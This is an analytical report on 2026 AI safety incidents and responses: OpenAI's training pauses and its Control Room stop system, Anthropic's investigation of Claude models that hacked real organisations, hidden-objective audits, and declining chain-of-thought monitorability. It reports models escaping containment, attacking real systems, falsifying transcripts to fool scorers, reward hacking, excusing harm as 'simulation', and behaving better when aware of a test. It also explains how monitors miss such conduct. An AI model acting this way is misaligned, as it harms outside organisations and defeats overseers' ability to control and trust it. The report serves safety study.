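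An early sign of trouble came on 4 July, when, according to 日本時事新聞, part of OpenAI's research infrastructure became unstable and went down, leading the company to open a security response the next day. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face and moved to shut it down. That was about two weeks after the first security response, and only then did OpenAI discover what the models were doing outside the company. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact.

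OpenAI then halted code execution and internet tools in its research clusters, a broad restriction that it partly lifted fairly quickly. It also shut off one model entirely, the research prototype that had done most of the work in the break-in. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had never planned to release it.

By 28 July the company had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. Anyone who stole a copy of the encrypted files would also need the key to use them. This is the closest that any real case in 2026 came to cutting a system off completely.

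It was also an unusually easy case, because the prototype had no customers and no release date. OpenAI gave up only a research tool and whatever it might still have learned from the prototype. Doing the same to a widely used model would mean withdrawing a service that people and businesses rely on.

Only the prototype was cut off completely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in, but the July update mentions no similar restriction on it. There may have been good reasons to treat the two differently, since the prototype was more capable and did most of the damage. But if the behaviour came from training methods that OpenAI uses for many of its models, restricting one prototype would not remove the cause.

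OpenAI also did not name a condition for bringing the prototype back, so the measure is better described as an emergency retirement. The company kept the model, so it could still be studied later.

### The summer pause in RL training and the Astra finding

The two-week halt in RL training was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August. Kahn dates the halt to late July, so it began before OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. That formal finding therefore cannot have prompted the halt, though earlier signs from Astra may have contributed.

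Outsiders had raised the question of the Critical threshold before OpenAI did. On 25 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the break-in might mean the company had already passed the threshold. This was hard to settle because the threshold refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and one of the experts said the flaws used in July might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI replied that a thorough review was under way.

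The finding of 7 August concerned a different model, Astra. OpenAI had stated in July that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the break-in, which would rule out Astra. The company announced no Critical finding about the model that had attacked a real target, while Astra, which had attacked nobody, looked capable enough to meet the definition. This is consistent with the framework, under which a model's rating depends on its ability and not its conduct, so an actual attack does not settle whether a model is Critical.

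During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. It had previously focused monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL training because it considered them the riskiest work, and had not monitored every other run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all RL training and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended this requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

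Some Astra work stayed paused after the two weeks ended, until OpenAI could move it into more secure environments. As a result, some researchers could resume their projects before others.

The largest planned RL run was on hold until smaller runs provided evidence of alignment. This is the most demanding condition in any of the four episodes, because it requires knowledge about the model as well as a better barrier around it. It is also the vaguest, since the announcement doesn't specify how many smaller runs are needed or what results would be good enough.

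Later events do not show what happened to that run. The September pause stopped all training of OpenAI's most capable models, so the run could not have gone ahead during it. By the time training restarted on 1 October, the company had repaired a fault in its network restrictions. That repair provided little evidence about whether a model trained at the largest scale would be aligned, so the restart did not by itself satisfy the condition set in August.

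### The September pause

On 20 September a model in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, contacted a public chatbot. According to Kahn, this was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures in August. The repairs made during the summer pause had not been enough.

OpenAI stopped the affected run that day. It later widened the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and to any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, described a broader halt, writing that all inference for these models had stopped. Under the narrower halt described in the company's written report, a researcher could still have put questions to a top model that had no tools.

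The length of the wider halt is also uncertain. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is eleven days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. If the decision was made that day and not just announced then, the wider pause lasted only six days, and other frontier work continued for about five days after the first run stopped, under network restrictions that had just failed.

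Condon connected the halt with summer incidents on US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out that OpenAI linked the pause to the separate event of 20 September in its report. Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it when he published.

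OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach it, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but an automatic stop that should have ended the run failed, and the model continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The assumptions, as OpenAI described them, did not cover what would happen after a detection.

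OpenAI required two things before training could resume: confirmation that it had closed the gap, and further attacks on the system by testers. To meet these conditions, the company rebuilt its training environments to work offline and added two independent layers of blocks, so that a fault in one would no longer be enough to let a model out. It also had its strongest models look for ways out. Training resumed on 1 October, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported.

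Both conditions concerned the barrier, and neither required OpenAI to explain why the model had looked for a way around it. OpenAI planned a new training run with improvements to alignment instead of training that model further. Starting again is reasonable when a model may have picked up a bad habit early on and nobody knows how ingrained it is. But it doesn't explain the old model's motives, and a new model can learn the same habit if the training still rewards it.

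Outsiders could not judge the evidence when training restarted, because OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* did not come out until 23 October, three weeks later. The paper describes the new containment and reports several weaknesses that the attacking models found in it. These findings are a good sign about the testing, since an attack that finds nothing may have been weak, but they are less reassuring about the barrier.

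OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops and new problems appear.

### How a stop order works

A stop begins with detection. In the system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They use little enough computation to run all the time. When one detects something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computation. These check the model's actions, any reasoning it has written and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

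If the investigators conclude that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes under the August rule to decide whether the alarm is real. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to 31 members of Congress on 2 September, saying it was working towards shutdown without human involvement for severe cases. The failed stop happened eighteen days later.

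The last step is the halt itself, which OpenAI rebuilt around Control Room, a central system it introduced in November. Research at an AI company involves many separate programs, written by different people for particular experiments. If each program has to contain its own stop function, some will lack one and others will have one that does not work. Every program has to request model output from the inference system, so Control Room can stop the work by refusing those requests, however badly a program is written.

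凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number, and Control Room marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output, the inference system checks whether it still has permission. Because the job is marked as terminated, the inference system rejects the request and the model produces nothing more.

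A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the inference system does not check with Control Room for every request. It stores a recent response and reuses it for a short time, which saves work when thousands of requests arrive. A job that received permission just before the stop order can therefore continue until the stored response expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

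Engineers also have to choose what happens when the stopping system breaks. In September a stop failed and the model kept running. Control Room has the opposite default, which OpenAI's *Control Room* presents as part of the design. If Control Room crashes, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. A fault in one central system can therefore halt all of the company's frontier research, which gives staff a strong reason to maintain it and perhaps some temptation to bypass it.

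The system covered all frontier research jobs in November, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. It cannot recall a sent message or a stolen file, and a program that the model has started on another machine may keep running. The isolation around the model has to deal with these effects, so it is still needed even when the model can be stopped quickly.

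### How long a model keeps running

A misbehaving model can keep running through three delays: the time until an alert, the time until somebody decides, and the time until the halt takes effect. On 20 September these lasted roughly 15, 3 and 150 minutes, for a total of about two hours and 48 minutes. The 150 minutes include everything between the acknowledgement and the manual stop, so some of that time may have been human hesitation.

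The table compares that total with what it might have been for the same incident under the November system. The last row uses the full time that OpenAI's August targets allow for an alert and a decision.

| Situation | Until the alert | Until the decision | Until the halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September, as it happened | 15 min | 3 min (acknowledgement only) | About 150 min | About 168 min |
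| Same alert, staff order a stop on acknowledging it | 15 min | 3 min | 35 s | About 19 min |
| Same alert, staff take the full half-hour | 15 min | 30 min | 35 s | About 46 min |
| Same alert, automatic stop | 15 min | None | 35 s | About 16 min |
| August targets used in full | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | About 61 min |

The final delay fell from 150 minutes to 35 seconds, a factor of about 257, but the total time the model runs before it stops would fall much less. It would be about a ninth of the September time if staff order a stop as soon as they acknowledge the alert, and more than a quarter if they use their full half-hour.

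Detection and decision now take up nearly all of the time. The 35-second halt accounts for about 3% of the total in the 19-minute case and little more than 1% in the 46-minute case. Raising the alert after five minutes instead of 15 would save ten minutes, about 17 times as much as eliminating the halt time entirely.

Judging by the figures, the September incident also involved a human failure, or at least a gap in the procedure. The half-hour allowed for a decision, counted from the alert, would have run out about 45 minutes into the incident, but the run continued for about two more hours. Perhaps the monitoring system did not give the alert its highest priority, or the person who acknowledged it believed the automatic stop had worked. A safeguard that people wrongly believe is working can be worse than none, because they stop checking for problems themselves.

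One way to stop a model sooner is to pause it first and decide afterwards whether the alarm was justified. The monitor for the long-task model already pauses a session before the user judges the alarm, and OpenAI's November rule takes the same approach when a model in training reaches the internet. A false alarm then wastes some computing time and delays the work, while a true one prevents the model from continuing. This works well for events that a machine can recognise reliably, but less well for vaguer suspicions, because people will soon switch off a monitor that stops large training runs several times a day for no reason.

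Exposure also depends on the number of agents, not only on the minutes they run. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and gave this as an example of how research use can be larger than anything it offers the public. If each agent in such a group took one action every ten seconds, the group would take about 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and more than a million in the 19 minutes shown in the second row. A single agent would take just over a hundred in the same 19 minutes. A time limit that is safe for one agent may be far too long for a large group, so it would make sense to set stricter limits for larger runs.

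All of these totals assume that the monitoring system detects something, and improving the halt would not have helped with any of the following incidents. In July, 15 days passed between OpenAI's first security response and its discovery of the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn reports that the company later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. In one, an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and TechSpot reports that the Australian authorities did not hear of it until September.

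OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all research and internal use of frontier models. That probably did more to reduce exposure than the faster halt, since it cuts delays from weeks to minutes wherever the monitors work. They work best on models that write down what they intend to do. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI now assesses how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release.

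### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which advanced models reached real organisations during evaluations. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations.

Anthropic had a similar incident, but when OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. Anthropic may have been right, because a company whose monitoring already covered its tests, or whose models had done less harm, would have had less to repair. But whether a pause is needed depends on details such as how long the models ran before anyone noticed, which can't be worked out from the number of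 organisations attacked.

By late September the heads of both companies were calling for AI development to slow down so that safeguards could catch up. Such calls don't stop a model by themselves. OpenAI's pauses took effect because the company controlled the machines, which also allowed it to end the pauses.

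## Finding out what the model was trying to do

Once a developer has stopped a model, investigators can try to work out why it misbehaved. They can preserve the records, review the model's actions and chain of thought, re-run the situation in isolation, question the model, examine its internal activity, and train variants of it to look for a cause. These methods can give different answers, so a developer that relies on only one may act on a wrong diagnosis.

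On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. In their reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

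### Preserving and searching the records

The basic record is the transcript, which contains what a model read, wrote and did during a task. The later steps also require a copy of the weights and enough of the original test environment to recreate the situation.

Finding the right transcripts can be difficult. In July Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Some transcripts were missing from that set, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but it only confirms that the search can find incidents like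 the ones Anthropic already knew about.

A model may also tamper with its own records. When METR studied the Hugging Face break-in, it had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had sent one another when they were supposed to be working separately. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, wrongly believing that the program scoring their work would read them, though every change METR saw was small. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

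### Reading the actions and the chain of thought

The actions in a transcript show what a model did, and the chain of thought may show why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

METR's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts changed the likely explanation for the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring program worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they were looking for a general method of fooling the scorer. A developer that thought the agents were after the answers might have guarded them better but left the impossible tasks in place.

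Written reasoning can also mislead investigators. The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. To check whether the evidence supported this, the company showed each result the model had received from its tools separately to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as simulated 72% of the time and ignored the question in the rest.

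Part of the difference arose because Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. But this does not explain why the original so often called a result simulated when fresh copies mostly judged such results to be real. Something in the original's longer context was also affecting its judgement.

The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the company removed the chain of thought. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. Investigators would therefore benefit from reviewing a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

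### Re-running the situation

In a replay, investigators start a copy of the model from a chosen point in an old transcript. They can change one detail and count how often the model's behaviour changes. Each version has to run many times because a model's output is partly random. A second AI model can simulate the outside systems, so the replay doesn't affect real ones.

Anthropic used such replays to test competing explanations for the three incidents. The others involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

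| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was real | It stopped pursuing the real target, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
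| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm prohibition from the operator | It left the target alone |
| Research model | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the target was real | It stopped in every replay, compared with 14% after a neutral statement |

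Opus 4.7 already knew that it was dealing with a real company, and more evidence of this had almost no effect on what it did. Its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission, so clearer limits on the task would probably have prevented most of that attack. Mythos 5 is more troubling, because evidence that changed what it wrote about the target barely changed its actions.

Replays can also show that a model behaved better in an incident than it usually would. In the original incident, the research model recognised that its target was a real company and ended its attack. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop may have been lucky, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

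Anthropic also tested when a reminder of the task's limits would work. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The model's own recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did. Developers should not expect one warning at the start to keep working on a long-running agent.

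Replays often begin after the model has started to misbehave, and its earlier actions may encourage it to continue. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise and ran models through it from the beginning. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The program running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they behave in ordinary use.

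### OpenAI's replay of earlier failures

OpenAI instead used replays to check its new safeguards before it restored staff access to the long-task model. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it reported replaying "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. It did not publish the number of environments, replays or actions caught.

Without those numbers, an outsider cannot calculate a detection rate or judge how much of the improvement was chance. The result does indicate that the model was still taking some unwanted actions, because the safeguards caught some. The test therefore supported an argument based on containment, but provided little evidence about why the model behaved as it did.

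Several uneventful replays may prove little about whether new safeguards work. If a model without safeguards repeats its misbehaviour in one replay out of ten, there is still a 35% chance that ten replays in a row will look clean. Investigators can run the same situations without the new safeguards, in a sealed environment, to find out how often the misbehaviour returns. They also need to try unfamiliar situations, because safeguards designed after a particular failure are likely to do best against that failure.

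### Questioning the model

Investigators can stop a transcript partway through, insert a question and let the model answer. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, asking at many points in a transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its harmful plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of its answers. Later in the transcript, that share fell almost to zero, even though the model had gathered more evidence that the systems were real.

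Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning, but 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Opus 4.7 also changed its answers. In 75% of samples, it said it had permission to access the real company's system. Investigators then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. The second question suggests the expected answer, so the concession may reflect the wording more than what the model had assumed during the attack.

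Contradictory answers from a model are still useful because they cannot all be honest reports of the same belief. They can show that the model's account is unreliable, but investigators need another method to find out which part, if any, is true. A model's later explanation may also be a new story based on the transcript, much like one an outside reader would write.

### Examining internal activity

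Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers have built tools that translate these into words. Anthropic used one called a natural language autoencoder, which produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations appears to represent. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a particular word.

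Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. The second tool detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and at 8.2% in comparable sentences. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down.

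Anthropic treated this evidence as weak. The first tool can produce false details, and the second produces only scores for single words. Their output can also have an innocent explanation. In 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the translated activations described the model as justifying its decision to continue. But the model was writing an argument for why its situation was simulated, so the translation may just have reflected that text.

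Investigators may have to depend on such tools more in future. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to nearer-term safety work, including investigations of misbehaviour. The team finds that translating a model's internal activity into text is useful enough to support monitors Anthropic already runs, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools are therefore a good source of leads for investigators to check with replays, but a poor basis on their own for clearing a model.

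### Retraining variants to find the cause

After examining the existing model, researchers can train variants with one part of the training changed and compare their behavior to learn what made the original behave as it did.

Anthropic used this approach to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. This is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to such an attack, but it does not establish that reward hacking caused the real one, because OpenAI's models were trained differently and the simulation was designed to make the attack easy.

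The company also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared in 3.4% of practice tasks early in RL training and in 2.0% near the end, so RL did not seem to be making them more common. In about 0.025% of tasks, the model excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Many of these tasks were flawed because their intended solution was unavailable. The company found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause or explain why Mythos 5 was especially prone to it.

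Anthropic can therefore reduce the behaviour, though it cannot fully explain where it came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to go further and establish whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer that waits to learn the cause would therefore have to accept a far longer delay than most of the pauses of 2026.

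### Searching for an aim that nobody has noticed

After an incident, investigators know which behaviour to explain, but alignment auditors may have to look for a hidden aim in a model that has not yet done anything suspicious. The only way to measure how well they do this is to give them a model whose hidden aim somebody already knows.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues created a model with a hidden objective for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. They trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the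 objective.

The exercise suggests that auditors need deep access, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show how much each helped. It also involved only one model and four teams. The researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about the flaws, which left evidence in the data. An aim that develops by accident during RL might leave no such evidence.

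Developers now report alignment audits in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly behind one earlier model and ahead of all its other predecessors. The company also disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it recognised these as transgressions.

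After the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. In the simulated exercise it built later, Opus 4.8 did something severely harmful in 39% of runs, less than half the rate for Mythos 5. The earlier rating may still have been accurate for the tests behind it, but none of those tests had given a model a cybersecurity task with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. It is also unsurprising that Mythos 5 did worst on a test based on its own failure.

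Newer models did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, in which Anthropic ran each model through 12 scenarios five times. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic was not tracking this behaviour when it trained the newer models, so they cannot have improved just by learning to pass this test.

They might, however, have recognised that it was a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar dispute between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, over another incident, which occurred while AISI was testing Mythos 5. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because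 of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The two explanations have opposite implications for whether to restart a paused model.

### When the reasoning becomes less informative

Several steps in an investigation depend on a model writing down what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this might not last. More RL training could make a model's reasoning harder to read, and training a model to give attractive final answers could also change the reasoning that leads to them. A developer might sensibly respond to misbehaviour by using the chain of thought to find and fix faulty practice tasks, but repeating this over several generations of models may favour reasoning that the developer's monitors do not catch.

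In March 2026, models still had difficulty controlling their reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this as reassuring. By November the outlook was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make models harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

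The OpenAI researchers found that the first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. RL and training on text written by other models can increase the second. Neither ability proves that a model is hiding anything, and the researchers describe both as imperfect measures. Together, though, the findings indicate that as models become more capable, their chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring them. Developers can't easily avoid the causes, because they are ordinary methods for building better models.

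Recent models show signs of this. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's own finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

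Even informative reasoning is useful only if a person or program interprets it correctly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. Anthropic's monitor failed that condition when it read Mythos 5's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

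### What a clean audit proves

Suppose that, before an audit, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. The audit detects such an aim 75% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of models that do not have one. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a hidden aim after a clean result:

(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.8%

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden aim, and the audit would miss 25 of them. It would correctly clear 855 of the other 900. That makes 880 cleared models, 25 of which would have a hidden aim. A clean result therefore lowers the risk of a hidden aim from one in ten to about one in 35.

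An alarm doesn't prove that a model has a hidden aim either. The audit would flag 75 models with a hidden aim and 45 without one, so about 38% of its alarms would be false.

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Evidence | Chance of a hidden aim after clean results |
|---|---|
| One audit | 2.8% |
| Two independent audits | 0.8% |
| Two audits with exactly the same blind spots | 2.8% |
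| One audit, starting from a 50% chance | 21% |
| One audit that detects only 25% of hidden aims | 8.1% |

A second audit helps only if it could catch something that the first one missed. Two teams that read the same chains of thought, or use the same AI model to grade the results, may miss mostly the same problems. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in its investigation and could not check all of their judgements by hand. A second audit that uses different evidence, such as the training data, would be better than one that repeats the first with new staff.

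Developers usually pause a model because it has done something alarming, so a starting probability of 10% may be too low. If the incident raises it to 50%, a clean audit still leaves a risk of about 20%.

The detection rate is the least certain of these numbers. In the planted-objective exercise, all three teams with full access succeeded and the one team without it failed, so the result does not establish a general detection rate of 75%. No one knows how well the same methods would find an aim that nobody had planted. The rate would also be lower if the model recognised the audit or kept its reasoning unwritten.

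### How many clean runs are enough

Testers can use a simpler calculation, called the rule of three, for behaviour they can observe directly. The same rule gave the limit for the 30,000 test tasks in the sample safety case. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so if testers see no failures in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

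With 150 clean runs, the number in Anthropic's simulated exercise, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2%. That might be acceptable for a few closely watched sessions. But if a developer then started 10,000 agents, as OpenAI did for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, that rate would mean 200 failures.

As in that safety case, the runs must resemble the intended use and be independent. Many replays from the same moment in one transcript tend to produce similar results, so 300 of them may provide much less information than 300 separate tasks. The rule also doesn't cover a trigger that never appears in the tests. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic could have run its existing evaluations any number of times without discovering how Mythos 5 would behave in an impossible exercise connected to the real internet.

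### Whether "understood" can be a yes-or-no condition

"Understood" is too vague to be the only condition for ending a pause, because people can't reliably tell whether it has been met. In July 2026 Anthropic had an explanation that matched what its models had written and could honestly have said the condition was met, but two months later it had rejected that explanation.

Investigators can also understand some behaviours better than others. Anthropic can explain Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well: the model assumed it had permission and mostly held back when it learned otherwise. The company knows several factors that make Mythos 5's behaviour more or less likely, but not why this model was so much worse than the others. It found no evidence in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing an aim beyond its assigned task. This finding is directly relevant to whether the models had plans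 of their own, but it has the same limits as any other clean audit.

Experts may end up partly reassured rather than certain. OpenAI once accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during RL training, which could have taught them to write reasoning that looked good. The company investigated and concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. Whether the remaining 20% of the concern justifies keeping a model paused depends on what the model will be able to do once it is running again.

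A developer can still set narrower conditions that are clearly either met or not met. It could require investigators to reproduce the misbehaviour often enough to measure it, find a change that reduces it below a stated rate, and predict how the model will act in new situations before running the tests. The prediction requirement would have exposed the problem with Anthropic's first diagnosis. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. In the replays, that evidence changed what the model wrote about the target, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

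## Releasing a model in stages or to chosen users

A developer that has doubts about a model can let some people use it before others. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer has to decide who gets access, how to verify them, what they may use the model for, which requests to block, what records to keep and when to let more people in.

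*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the gaps between stages as time to watch for malicious use and research possible harms. A gap is therefore useful only if the developer could learn something during it that would change the next step. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early, much-debated attempt at this approach.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing worries about malicious uses in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Its later report on the decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as examples. OpenAI published a much smaller version at first and three larger ones over the next nine months.

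| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the models' output and a basic method for detecting it |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the process and a model agreement for sharing unreleased versions |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

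Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the released versions and gave four research institutions access to the full model. The institutions studied whether the model's text fooled readers, whether extremists could use it, how biased it was and how easily a computer could detect its output. OpenAI also spoke with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. People had hand-picked some of the GPT-2 articles, so unselected output would probably have seemed less credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9%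 accurate. A detector that is wrong 5% of the time would flag 50,000 out of a million genuine articles.

Cornell also had people rate the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a sensible use of stages, because OpenAI compared the danger of the next version with that of one already public. But credible text was only one of OpenAI's worries, and anyone could now train the largest version on propaganda. Other groups had released bigger models by then, so withholding this one would have achieved little. OpenAI kept to its original plan partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

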